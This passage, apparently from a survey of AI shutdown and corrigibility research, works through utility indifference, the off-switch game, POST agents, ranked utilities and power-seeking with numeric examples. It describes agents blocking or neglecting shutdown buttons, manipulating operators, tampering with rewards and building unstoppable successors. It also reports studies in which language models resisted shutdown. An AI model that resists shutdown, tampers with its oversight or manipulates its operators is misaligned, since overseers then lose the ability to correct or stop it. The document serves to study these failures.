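The first term of f adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. For any first action a₁, the agent's expected utility is then E[U_N | no press; a₁] whether or not the button is pressed, so it gains nothing by changing the odds of a press. After a press, the agent can no longer affect f, so it takes the action that maximizes U_S, which is to shut down.

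In the example, f = 10 − 0 = 10. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0 + 10) = 10 and blocking it is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. If the value of continuing rises to 20, f also rises to 20, and blocking the button is still worth 1 less than leaving it alone.

### Buttons that break and successors without them

Soares and colleagues prove that, until somebody presses the button, this agent acts exactly like one that maximises U_N and believes nobody will press it. This behaviour satisfies the fifth desideratum but rules out satisfying the fourth.

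Suppose the button will stop working unless the agent gives up 1 unit of utility to repair it. With repairs, continuing is worth 9, and the correction makes a press worth 9 as well. Without repairs, continuing is worth 10, so the agent lets the button break. It has no incentive to disable the button, but it won't give up any utility to keep it working either. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia-style article, lists an agent that wants to preserve its switch as one aim of this research, which the formula does not achieve.

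The same goes for anything the agent builds. In one of the paper's examples, the agent starts a construction project and writes software to control heavy machinery. Suppose that U_S gives −1,000 if the machinery keeps running after a press, and that including a working stop command in the software lowers the agent's utility by 1. If the agent leaves out the stop command, f becomes 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, and a press is worth −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. If the agent includes it, a press is worth 9. The correction cancels the whole penalty, so no penalty in U_S, however large, would lead the agent to include the stop command.

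Soares and colleagues conclude that the fourth and fifth desiderata conflict as stated. An agent that uses resources to ensure that stop commands work does not behave exactly like one that maximises U_N. Somebody has to decide how much it should use, because without a limit the agent might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

### Managing the news

The correction has another odd effect, because it depends on the utility the agent expects given that nobody presses the button. Suppose a fair coin toss will give the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] would be 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though this doesn't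 make heads more likely.

An agent that can't build an arm might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that people press the button for it. This violates the third desideratum. An agent that expected people to shut it down after good news would have a reason to change how they react, which violates the second. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might help. If we set the button to "not pressed" and leave everything else alone, as in a structural causal model, the coin still lands heads half the time. The agent then gains nothing from the arm, so it won't build one if doing so has even a slight downside.

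### When avoiding the button brings a small gain

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests shutdown buttons on systems that learn people's values from their recommendations. Such a system has a reason to accept shutdown if it is uncertain about people's goals in the right way, which is a different approach from making it indifferent to the button. Carey asks what happens when the programmers have made a mistake.

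In these games, the system has a 10 per cent chance of a sign error in its reward function. It can take a safe action worth 1 to people, or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with even odds. A faulty system evaluates the −50 as 54, so it takes the risky action whatever anyone recommends. People lose 50 in 5 per cent of cases, an average loss of 2.5, and can never gain more than 2, so the game has a negative value for them however well they play. Adding a shutdown button makes no difference if the system can choose whether to obey it, because a faulty system has no reason to obey. If the programmers hard-code the system to shut down on request, people can get 1 when the system works properly and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.9.

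That holds only if the system can't bypass the button. When it can, Carey tries two remedies. A large reward for shutting down makes the system shut down even when it is working properly, so it achieves nothing. A simple form of utility indifference gives the system whatever reward it would have expected from the point where people can press the button. If avoiding that point slightly reduces the system's reward, it submits to the button and people get 0.9 again. If avoiding that point slightly increases its reward, for example because the system can use the button's parts for something else, it avoids the button and the game is again a losing one.

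The formula of Soares and colleagues has the same weakness. If the agent gained 0.1 by blocking the button instead of losing 1, blocking would be worth 10.1 and leaving the button alone would be worth 10. Indifference only removes the agent's interest in whether the button is pressed, so any small side benefit can decide whether the agent blocks it. Programmers could tell an exactly indifferent agent to let people break the tie, but Carey points out that the agent would then defer to them at every step where shutdown was possible, and they would get little benefit from its autonomy.

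Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small verified module rather than on the correctness of the system's entire reward function and prior beliefs. This is good advice for machine-checked proofs, because people can specify and verify a small module. But in Carey's own games, the hard-coded module works perfectly and still doesn't help once the system has a way around it. A proof about the module would also need a proof covering everything the system could do to avoid it.

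### Holtman's construction

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) offers the most detailed attempt to repair utility indifference. Its running example is an agent in charge of a car factory that makes ten cars at each step. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People increasingly dislike petrol cars and will press a button after the sixth step, after which the agent earns −2 for each petrol car. The agent can give up one car per step to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, it lobbied for delay in every simulation where lobbying had any effect.

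Holtman's correction is a bonus when the press happens, equal to

f = V_N − V_S

where V_N is the total reward that an agent with the normal goals would go on to earn from that moment, and V_S is the total that an agent with the post-press goals would earn. With this bonus, the agent stopped lobbying altogether. The formula doesn't contain the phrase "given no press", which causes the trouble with the coin. When Holtman simulated a similar gamble, the version based on Soares and colleagues took it even with a 30 per cent chance of winning, while the new one never took it at less than 50 per cent. The older version also breaks down when the agent is certain that a press is coming, because an expectation given an event of zero probability is undefined.

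Holtman's model also treats the agent's reward function as part of the world, so the agent or something else could alter it. This gives the agent a reason to protect the goals that take effect after the button is pressed. If it changed them, it would earn less after a press by its current standards, but f would still subtract the full amount that an unaltered agent could have earned.

This protects the goals but not the equipment needed to carry them out. In one simulation, a process would later disable electric car production unless the agent gave up one car to prevent it. The agent kept the car, for the same reason that the agent in the earlier example let its button break. Holtman therefore adds a sixth desideratum, that the agent should maintain whatever it needs for a minimally successful shutdown, and a penalty of 10,000 at any step where V_S is below a set level. With the penalty,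 the agent gave up the car to protect the electric line, and it stopped building a second petrol line that nobody could switch off. But the penalty would not prevent it from building an unstoppable line that makes only petrol engines, because the post-press goals count finished cars, not engines.

Holtman proves the first and fifth desiderata, the fifth with an exception for the new penalty. The proof needs three constraints:

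- The agent's best action always leaves its reward function intact.
- The reward for an event does not depend on which reward function the agent has.
- Nothing in the world responds to which reward function the agent has.

The other desiderata depend on engineering and on expectations about how agents behave. The second and third depend on making tampering require substantial resources. For example, a control centre could keep sending signed messages that permit the agent to continue, and the agent would treat silence as a button press. The fourth depends on Holtman's plausible but unproven expectation that capable agents will mostly prefer subagents they can control, since their own plans may change.

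Each constraint matters. If somebody offers the agent six petrol cars to delete its correction term, the agent accepts. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars, but it also makes the agent easier to blackmail, because the agent will give up two cars to avert even an implausible threat to that function. If the third constraint fails, the agent can build a device that detects the post-press reward function and sabotages electric car production. The device never goes off in reality, but it lowers V_S in the agent's calculations. This raises the bonus, and the agent then lobbies for an earlier press to collect it sooner. Holtman found this problem while trying to complete the proof without the third constraint, and fixed it with a more complicated correction.

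An agent of this kind also wastes resources. In one simulation, it spent the last step before the button was pressed upgrading a petrol line that, by its own predictions, it would never use. Holtman reports that later work found a case where an agent meets all six desiderata and still lobbies "for other reasons".

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Soares and colleagues wrote their desiderata in terms of the agent's incentives. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, instead define corrigible behaviour by what the agent does and what follows from it. In their model, the agent makes a first decision, a human then requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent decides whether to comply. S = 0 means that the agent and all its subagents have shut down, and H = 0 means that the human has requested this. U is the human's utility, with zero as a neutral level. A policy is *shutdown instructable*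 if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If we set H to 0, the agent shuts down with certainty: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- **Vigilance.** With certainty, the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they would be better off on average if the agent shut down than if it continued.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

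Caution is required because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If switching it off would be a disaster, even a vigilant human would leave it on.

Carey and Everitt prove that any shutdown instructable policy gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. When shutting down is better, the vigilant human asks for it and the agent obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. The policy therefore does at least as well as always shutting down, which is worth at least zero by the caution condition. Suppose a chatbot is worth 1 to half its users and −1 to the other half, and shutting it down is worth 0. If it lets users decide for themselves whether to shut it down and then obeys them, it is worth 0.5 on average. Corrigibility alone gives no such guarantee, because it is logically independent of net benefit to humans, according to *Core Safety Values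 for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). Carey and Everitt get the guarantee by building the human's welfare into two of their three conditions.

Carey and Everitt also show why obedience matters even when an agent already knows what people want. A chatbot could manipulate its users into asking for the opposite of what they want and then do the opposite of what they ask, so that every user gets the right result. But if a user came to care about being obeyed, the chatbot would still manipulate and disobey them. Carey and Everitt call an agent non-obstructive if, after people's preferences and behaviour change, they still do at least as well as they would by shutting it down. They prove that an agent is non-obstructive across all changes that leave the human vigilant exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

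The definition covers manipulation only in part. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would still let it continue because the total effect is good. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this, but they also write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information. That claim seems too strong. Suppose an agent's work is worth 1 in nine cases out of ten and −5 in the tenth, shutdown is worth 0, and the agent hides which case it is in. The average is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so a human who lets it continue counts as vigilant. If the human had known which case it was, they would have stopped the agent in the tenth case and averaged 0.9.

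Obedience is the only condition that doesn't mention the human's welfare, and it requires a definition of shutdown. Turning off the computer is enough to shut down a simple program. It could be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and it might not stop a task that the system has passed to other agents. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent told to shut down while constructing a building should drop the controls of its cranes at once or stay active for days to take the building down.

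### The four conditions for utility indifference

Carey and Everitt use their definition to test utility indifference. They prove that it produces a *weakly* shutdown instructable policy, which obeys every request that the human actually makes under that policy, though perhaps not requests that would never arise. The theorem assumes a large enough penalty for ignoring a request, and four further conditions:

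| Condition | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. If the agent's first decision is the best one for its normal goal, assuming no shutdown request, the human is vigilant | The human's attention and judgement |
| 2. After any such decision, the agent is still able to obey | The agent, its subagents and the shutdown equipment |
| 3. Whatever the agent's policy, the human might request shutdown and might not | The human's behaviour, and the agent's power over it |
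| 4. Whatever the agent's policy, shutting it down leaves the human with an expected utility of at least zero | The human's welfare, and how far people depend on the agent |

Only the second condition is mainly about the machine, and it rules out by assumption the failure that Soares and colleagues found. In the repair example, the best first decision for the normal goal is to let the button break. The agent then can't obey, so the condition is false. The third condition excludes any model in which the agent can make a request impossible, for instance by blocking the only button. The fourth assumes that no available policy makes the agent indispensable.

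The first condition matters most. It assumes that an agent pursuing its normal goal, with no interest in the button, will leave people informed and alert enough to use the button well. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, the agent gets a small extra reward for manipulating its operator, whatever the operator then requests. A manipulated operator sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when it is needed, which causes a loss of 4. The utility-indifferent agent manipulates the operator for the extra reward, not to prevent a shutdown request, and then obeys every request it receives. The operator's expected utility is −0.25, which is worse than shutting the agent down at the start.

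A verifier could confirm that an agent computes the correction term properly, and perhaps that its shutdown equipment still works after each decision in the world model. To prove that people would ask for shutdown in time, it would also need a model of what they notice, what they conclude from it and whether they act. Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that anyone could make this part of a world model both readable and accurate. Without it, a proof would show only that the agent shuts down when asked.

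Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, removes some of the other assumptions. The agent maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]

where R_N is its normal reward and R_S is −k if it fails to shut down and 0 otherwise. It prepares for both instructions, and because the formula sets the instruction directly, the agent gains nothing by trying to influence it. In the repair example, fixing the button is worth 9 and letting it break is worth 10 − k, so the agent fixes it whenever k is above 1. The choice of k therefore settles how much the agent will spend on staying correctable, the question that Soares and colleagues left open. Carey and Everitt prove that this method gives full shutdown instructability for some value of k, provided that an obedient policy exists and that the best policies are cautious and keep the human vigilant. The last assumption is nearly the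 same as before, and the manipulation example defeats causal indifference too.

Carey and Everitt also propose a method that avoids the assumption, in which the agent maximises any chosen reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution as hard constraints. If some policy meets all three, the method is guaranteed to find one. But to check vigilance and caution, the developers would need the human's true utility function. If they had it, they could tell the agent to maximise it, whereas a shutdown button is meant to protect people when the developers have got that function wrong.

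## Shutdown defined through uncertainty, incomplete preferences and ranked goals

Carey and Everitt's last method fails because developers don't know the human's true utility function. An older idea is to make the robot uncertain about that function too. If a robot is trying to help someone but isn't sure what she wants, her reaching for the off switch is evidence that it was about to do something she would dislike.

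### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models shutdown as a game between one human and one robot. The robot moves first. It can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and having the robot off is worth 0. The human knows U. The robot's goal is the best result for the human, but it has only a probability distribution over U.

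Suppose U is 4 with probability 0.75 and −4 with probability 0.25. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3. Waiting is therefore better than the next best option by 1. The general formula for this advantage is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

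The first term is what the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is what it would lose by acting at once. Neither can be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that with a rational human, waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

This result is stronger than indifference. The robot gains from waiting because the human's decision depends on U. If the robot treated a press as a random event, waiting would give it a mixture of U and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two.

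The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting has an expected value of 3(1 − e) − e, or 3 − 4e, so the robot bypasses her if she is wrong more than a quarter of the time. If the robot becomes 95 per cent sure that the action is good, it bypasses her if she is wrong more than one time in 20. A robot that keeps learning about people will usually grow more confident, and so will bypass them at lower error rates. When the robot is completely certain, waiting is guaranteed to be optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

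Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a faulty robot can be just as certain, as in Carey's games with the sign error, and people need the switch most when the robot is certain and wrong.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rebuild the off-switch game so that the robot learns the human's utilities from her past choices. They prove that if her rationality is limited, the robot stays under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what she wants, so a network that outputs a single best guess is not enough. They also prove that a person forced to choose between options she finds incomparable will look irrational to the robot, since she may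 choose differently on different days. In the off-switch game, the robot defers less to a human who looks irrational. Developers commonly train language models on such forced choices, asking people which of two answers is better.

### An assistant with private information

The human in the original game knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Leaving the code unrun is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs for both of them:

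| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide from the version number alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she allows it. The average across both versions is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. The human and assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. A perfectly helpful assistant working for a perfectly rational human therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch.

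Communication can fix this. If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, she would decide correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either player can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. Always waiting is also optimal if the assistant's observations add nothing to the human's, and never waiting is optimal if the human's add nothing to the assistant's. But giving the human more information, giving the assistant less, or opening a channel for short messages can each make the assistant defer less often.

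The model still assumes that both players want exactly the same thing, that both know the rules of the game, and that asking doesn't reduce the payoff. In the earlier example with U equal to 4 or −4, the robot would act alone if asking reduced the payoff by more than 1.

In the file example, the human is better off if the assistant bypasses the switch. An assistant can therefore serve her interests without leaving her in control of the switch, and uncertainty about her preferences leads it only to serve her interests. To prove even that, a verifier would need to know that the assistant's beliefs give her actual preferences a nonzero probability.

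### Thornley's theorems

Other work doesn't assume that the agent wants what people want. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines the task as designing agents that shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. These requirements are close to the Soares list without the demand about subagents and successors.

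Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent that can raise, lower or leave unchanged the chance that its shutdown button is pressed. Five of the theorem's six assumptions are principles of rational choice, for example that the agent's preferences are transitive, that they don't depend on which other options are available, and that the agent plans by predicting its own later choices. The sixth is that the agent cares about what follows from its actions and not about whether it has tampered with the button. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects after one. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably cause the press.

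The second theorem, as Benavoli and colleagues summarise it, is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference one way or the other. In the third, Thornley shows that the more an agent cares about the future, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate the button. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 a day for as long as it runs, starting tomorrow, and can cut the chance of a permanent shutdown today by 40 percentage points. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, its future rewards are worth 9 today, so it will sacrifice up to 3.6 to reduce that chance. With a factor of 0.99, they are worth 99 and it will sacrifice up to 39.6.

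Developers could make an agent indifferent to shutdown, but ordinary indifference ends as soon as either option changes in value, which is why utility indifference recalculates the balance every time. Thornley instead drops completeness, the assumption that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Without completeness, an agent can lack a preference between two options and still lack one after either changes slightly in value. For example, someone choosing between careers in law and music may have no preference, and may still have none after the law firm adds £100 to its offer.

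### Preferences only between histories of equal length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a complete history of what the agent does and what happens until the agent shuts down. The agent can prefer one ten-day history to another, but it has no preference between a ten-day history and a one-day history, however good or bad either is.

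Agents rarely choose a history outright, because their actions only change the odds. Thornley therefore proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a property called Neutrality+: the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the probability of each length. Suppose an agent will run for either one day or ten, and can pay 1 to block its button:

| | Chance of running for only one day | Earns if it runs for one day | Earns if it runs for ten days | Expected earnings |
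|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Block the button | 10% | 1 | 9 | 8.2 |

An ordinary agent blocks the button because blocking gives it 8.2 rather than 6. A neutral agent leaves the button alone because blocking is worse by 1 however long the agent runs. Thornley calls this second comparison timestep dominance, and an earlier version of the proposal, in a forum post also called *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), depends on it.

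The argument works because blocking the button leaves the agent worse off. If blocking it brought a gain of 0.1, the agent would get 2.1 or 10.1 and would block it, so POST shares this weakness with utility indifference. A neutral agent also won't accept a loss to repair a failing button, because the repair would leave it worse off at every length and change only the odds of each length.

Some critics argue that gaps in an agent's preferences can lead it to make bad sequences of choices. Suppose an agent has no preference between a one-day history and either a good or a poor ten-day history. It could swap the good ten-day history for the one-day history, then swap that for the poor ten-day history, and end up with something it likes less than what it started with. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a forum post written after a 2023 research programme, Sami Petersen presents theorems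 meant to show that such agents can avoid this outcome.

A commenter on Petersen's post raises a worse possibility, that an agent with no preference about the button might settle arbitrarily on a plan in which nobody presses it, then stop its operators from changing that. Whether it does so presumably depends on how much it would have to give up to stop them. Another commenter, on Thornley's 2024 post, objects that an agent that plans as though nobody will shut it down would openly build a successor. A neutral agent would at least have no reason to give anything up to hide the successor, so people might notice it in time.

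Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents towards this target in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. They score a policy on two measures:

Neutrality = −Σ P(L = l) log₂ P(L = l)

Usefulness = Σ P(L = l) × (coins expected at length l) / (most coins possible at length l)

L is the length of the history, and both sums run over all possible lengths. Neutrality is highest when every length is equally likely, so the agent should in effect choose its lifespan at random and then do its best within it. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. But Usefulness measures what the agent achieves as a share of what was possible at each length, so it doesn't fall when the agent misses a longer and richer history. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button to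 get five steps and collect 100 coins. An agent that always presses the button collects 100 coins and one that presses it half the time averages 50.5, yet both have a Usefulness of 1.

### The 2026 dispute

The coin example is based on one by the philosopher David Thorstad. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), he argues that POST imposes a high "safety tax", because longer histories are often better and an agent should be able to prefer them. This objection only partly applies to the grid world, where the agent gets the extra coins by delaying shutdown, which the training is supposed to discourage. The problem is more serious if other things can end a history. If a flat battery counts as an ending, a neutral delivery robot has no reason to spend time recharging. Developers would have to specify which endings the agent should be neutral about.

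Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that it would be hard to avert catastrophe by switching an AI system off. He accepts the mathematics of Thornley's first theorem but argues that it describes the wrong situation, because nobody in it has asked the agent to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not but drops it when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked.

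This could happen in two ways. The request might change the agent's beliefs, since people who urgently ask a system to stop have probably seen something wrong. Or the agent might care about respecting requests for their own sake, in which case Thornley's sixth assumption is false. Thorstad says anyone who thinks shutdown will be difficult must explain why agents would have neither motive, even when people tell them emphatically that a catastrophe is coming.

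The reply is fair as a response to the theorem, but each of his answers relies on a design that developers would still have to achieve. An agent that updates on the request is the robot in the off-switch game, and it may be too confident to update enough. An agent that cares about requests must care about them more than about its work, which is what ranked goals are meant to ensure.

Thorstad also doubts the experimental evidence. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen language models solved maths problems and were then warned that requesting another problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable, all from 2025, avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent or less for two of them but only to 72 per cent for xAI's Grok 4. In a separate test of three leading models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated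 the behaviour by explaining how to comply. Thorstad points out that nothing dangerous depended on these tasks. However, Benavoli and colleagues note that most models in Schlatter's study resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which developers normally intend to take priority over the user's prompt.

### Prompting its own shutdown

Soares and Thornley both forbid an agent from causing its shutdown button to be pressed, while Thorstad would allow the agent to do so to avert a catastrophe. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) goes much further. Like *Shutdown-seeking AI*, it makes shutdown the system's primary goal and useful work a secondary one.

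In Conitzer's design, the system runs inside a weak sandbox, which sits inside a strong one, with a simple shutdown button between the two. Any ability that would worry people should be enough to escape the weak sandbox. For example, developers could set up a public web page that shuts the system down when the system visits it, so a system that gained unrestricted web access would use that access to switch itself off. A less capable system can't reach the button, so it continues its work.

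Conitzer lists many ways this could go wrong. The system might destroy a great deal to make sure it stays off, or launch other AI systems to check that it stays off. Operators who found that their system kept shutting down might strengthen the inner sandbox until the shutdowns stopped, which would remove the protection. People might also depend on a system for years before it found the button.

A complete ban on causing the shutdown button to be pressed seems too strict. Suppose an assistant notices that its own code is corrupted, and its operators will switch it off if it reports this. The report would cause a press, so a verifier that applied the ban literally would reject the assistant. A better specification would forbid the agent to do damage or mislead people in order to get the button pressed, but would permit true reports.

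### Obedience above everything else

Benavoli and colleagues prove Thornley's results again in their own framework. They show that an agent can't be both shutdownable and useful if the value of obeying the shutdown instruction and the value of the task are independent and add up. An agent can be both only if its preference about shutdown depends on what the human has said, so that it prefers to shut down if she says "shut down" and to carry on otherwise.

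A valuable enough task can still outweigh any finite value placed on obedience. If obeying is worth 1,000, the agent will disobey for a task worth 1,001. Benavoli and colleagues therefore make obedience infinitely more valuable than the task. They give up the Archimedean property, which says that enough of any smaller good eventually outweighs a larger one. The result is a lexicographic, or dictionary-like, ordering, in which the agent compares two options by obedience first and looks at the task only if they tie.

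Ties are rare when outcomes are uncertain. An agent of this kind would abandon any amount of work to cut the chance of missing a shutdown instruction from one in a billion to one in two billion. Soares and colleagues worried about this kind of endless checking. To prevent it, developers would need to choose a threshold below which differences in probability count as ties.

### Nayebi's impossibility result

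In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (July 2025), Aran Nayebi argues that no single reward can make an agent corrigible. The agent in his proposition maximises the discounted sum of its rewards, in a world with three special features:

- a shutdown action, after which its reward is 0 forever;
- a tampering action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine one;
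- some catastrophic states in which the reward is mistakenly positive.

The agent refuses to shut down whenever continuing has a positive value, and it tampers as soon as it can. If the largest genuine reward is 1 per step, tampering yields 2.1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, then working without tampering is worth at most 10 and tampering is worth 21. Nayebi also argues that the agent would go through a catastrophe to reach a large reward behind it, although an agent that could tamper would not need to. He concludes that no single reward function can satisfy all five Soares desiderata across every environment of this kind.

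The result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the reward after shutdown is 0 even if somebody has asked the agent to shut down, so the agent can't be rewarded for obeying. The second is that the agent values whatever rewards it will receive after tampering. An agent that judged the future by its present goals would have no reason to want those rewards.

### Five utilities in order of priority

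Nayebi's alternative uses five utilities in a version of the partially observable off-switch game where the assistant can also send messages:

| Rank | Utility | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | 1 if the assistant waits for approval, −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off |
| 2 | Switch access | Minus the change in the expected chance that the off switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
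| 4 | Low impact | Minus the average change in how well the assistant could meet a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing |
| 5 | Task | Ordinary usefulness, between −B and B |

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0 that also satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅

where c is the smallest impact penalty that can occur, a number between −1 and 0. If B = 1 and c = −0.5, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 are enough. An assistant that waits then scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if everything else goes badly. One that acts alone scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, even if everything else goes well. So it always waits.

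Nayebi uses similar comparisons to prove that in a single round every optimal assistant waits, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages, minimizes its impact, and pursues the task within those limits. This holds whatever each side knows. In the file-deletion game, the assistant would wait even with legacy code. If the low-impact utility allowed it, the assistant could also tell the human which code it had, and the pair would then get the full average of 2. Nayebi therefore handles the demand about causing a press sensibly, because the assistant can report a fault but may not switch itself off or lie to get somebody else to do it.

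The theorem assumes that somebody can compute all five utilities. The truthfulness utility scores each sentence against the actual state of the world, so it penalises honest mistakes and allows misleading truths such as Mary's answer about Valentino, which would score 1. The switch-access utility counts any change, so repairing a broken switch is penalised as much as breaking a working one. The assistant waits for approval because the largest weight rewards doing so. An assistant that takes thousands of actions a day would have to ask thousands of times, and the people approving its requests would soon stop reading them.

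Nayebi proves that if developers have to learn the utilities from data, the chance of a failure in one round is at most a constant times the error in the learned utilities. If the learned total is off by 0.01, the bound is 4 × 0.01 × 3.2, or about 13 per cent, where 3.2 comes from the weights above. The abstract describes this error as a mean squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible history. That is much harder to establish, and an agent that searches for high scores will tend to find the histories where the learned utilities are wrong.

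The guarantee for many rounds is weaker still. A violation now might bring large rewards later, so the safety margins have to exceed the assistant's total possible gains in all later rounds. Nayebi notes that larger weights can't achieve this when the discount factor γ is ½ or more, and suggests capping rewards in that case. But his conditions require an even smaller γ, because they also apply to the margin for the low-impact utility. That margin is at most α₄, while the possible later gains are more than 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ). So γ has to be below 1/9, which few useful agents could satisfy, since it means valuing a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now.

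The guarantee that people benefit over many rounds also requires a task utility of at least B in every safe round. Since B is the maximum, every round would have to be perfect, and the formula then allows no error.

The assistant also maximises the sum of the five utilities over time, so Nayebi's impossibility result seems to apply to his own design if the assistant can tamper with that sum. Separate utilities help developers see and measure what they are rewarding, but they don't remove the incentive to tamper.

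### Whether these are one concept

The three approaches give different answers in simple cases:

| Case | Assistant unsure of human preferences | Agent with POST and Neutrality+ | Agent with ranked utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is sure its action is good, but the human may wrongly stop it | Acts without asking | Won't pay to prevent a press | Waits and obeys |
| The switch will break unless it pays for maintenance | Pays if the human's judgement is worth more than the cost | Doesn't pay | Pays |
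| Blocking the switch brings a small side benefit | Leaves it alone if the human's judgement is worth more | Blocks it | Leaves it alone |
| It finds evidence that it is dangerous | Asks the human or switches itself off | Won't pay to report it | Reports it and waits |

Further training or extra rules could remove some of these differences. A developer could train a POST agent to maintain its switch, for instance. But the approaches also disagree about what counts as success. The off-switch game aims at the human's welfare, and so do Carey and Everitt, who count a shutdown problem as solved if the human's expected utility is not negative. By that standard, an assistant that ignores the switch can succeed. Thornley wants an agent with no motive to resist shutdown, and such an agent can succeed while being useless or harmful until somebody presses the button. Nayebi gives obedience the highest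 priority. A forum post, *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, describes an agent that pursues one goal until the button is pressed and a different one afterward, and it treats shutting down as only an example of the second goal.

These definitions all involve an off switch, but they describe different properties, and proving one doesn't prove the others. For example, the assistant in the file-deletion game provably does the best thing for its user, but a verifier that checked whether it ever bypasses the off switch would reject it.

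## Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Money, computing power and access to other people's accounts are useful for most goals, as is staying switched on. Many researchers therefore expect capable AI systems to seek power even if nobody tells them to. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker have suggested that this fear comes from imagining machines as ambitious humans. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, later revised), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with a formal definition of power and theorems about which actions are best for most goals. Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent does if it prefers to keep running, and Turner and colleagues ask how many goals would give it that preference.

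### The average best value

They treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it for each state of a Markov decision process:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, γ is the discount factor, and R is a reward function representing one possible goal. E is the average over a range of goals that somebody has to choose. V*_R(s, γ) is the value of the best policy for R starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into an average per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

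Power-seeking is always relative to another action. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER.

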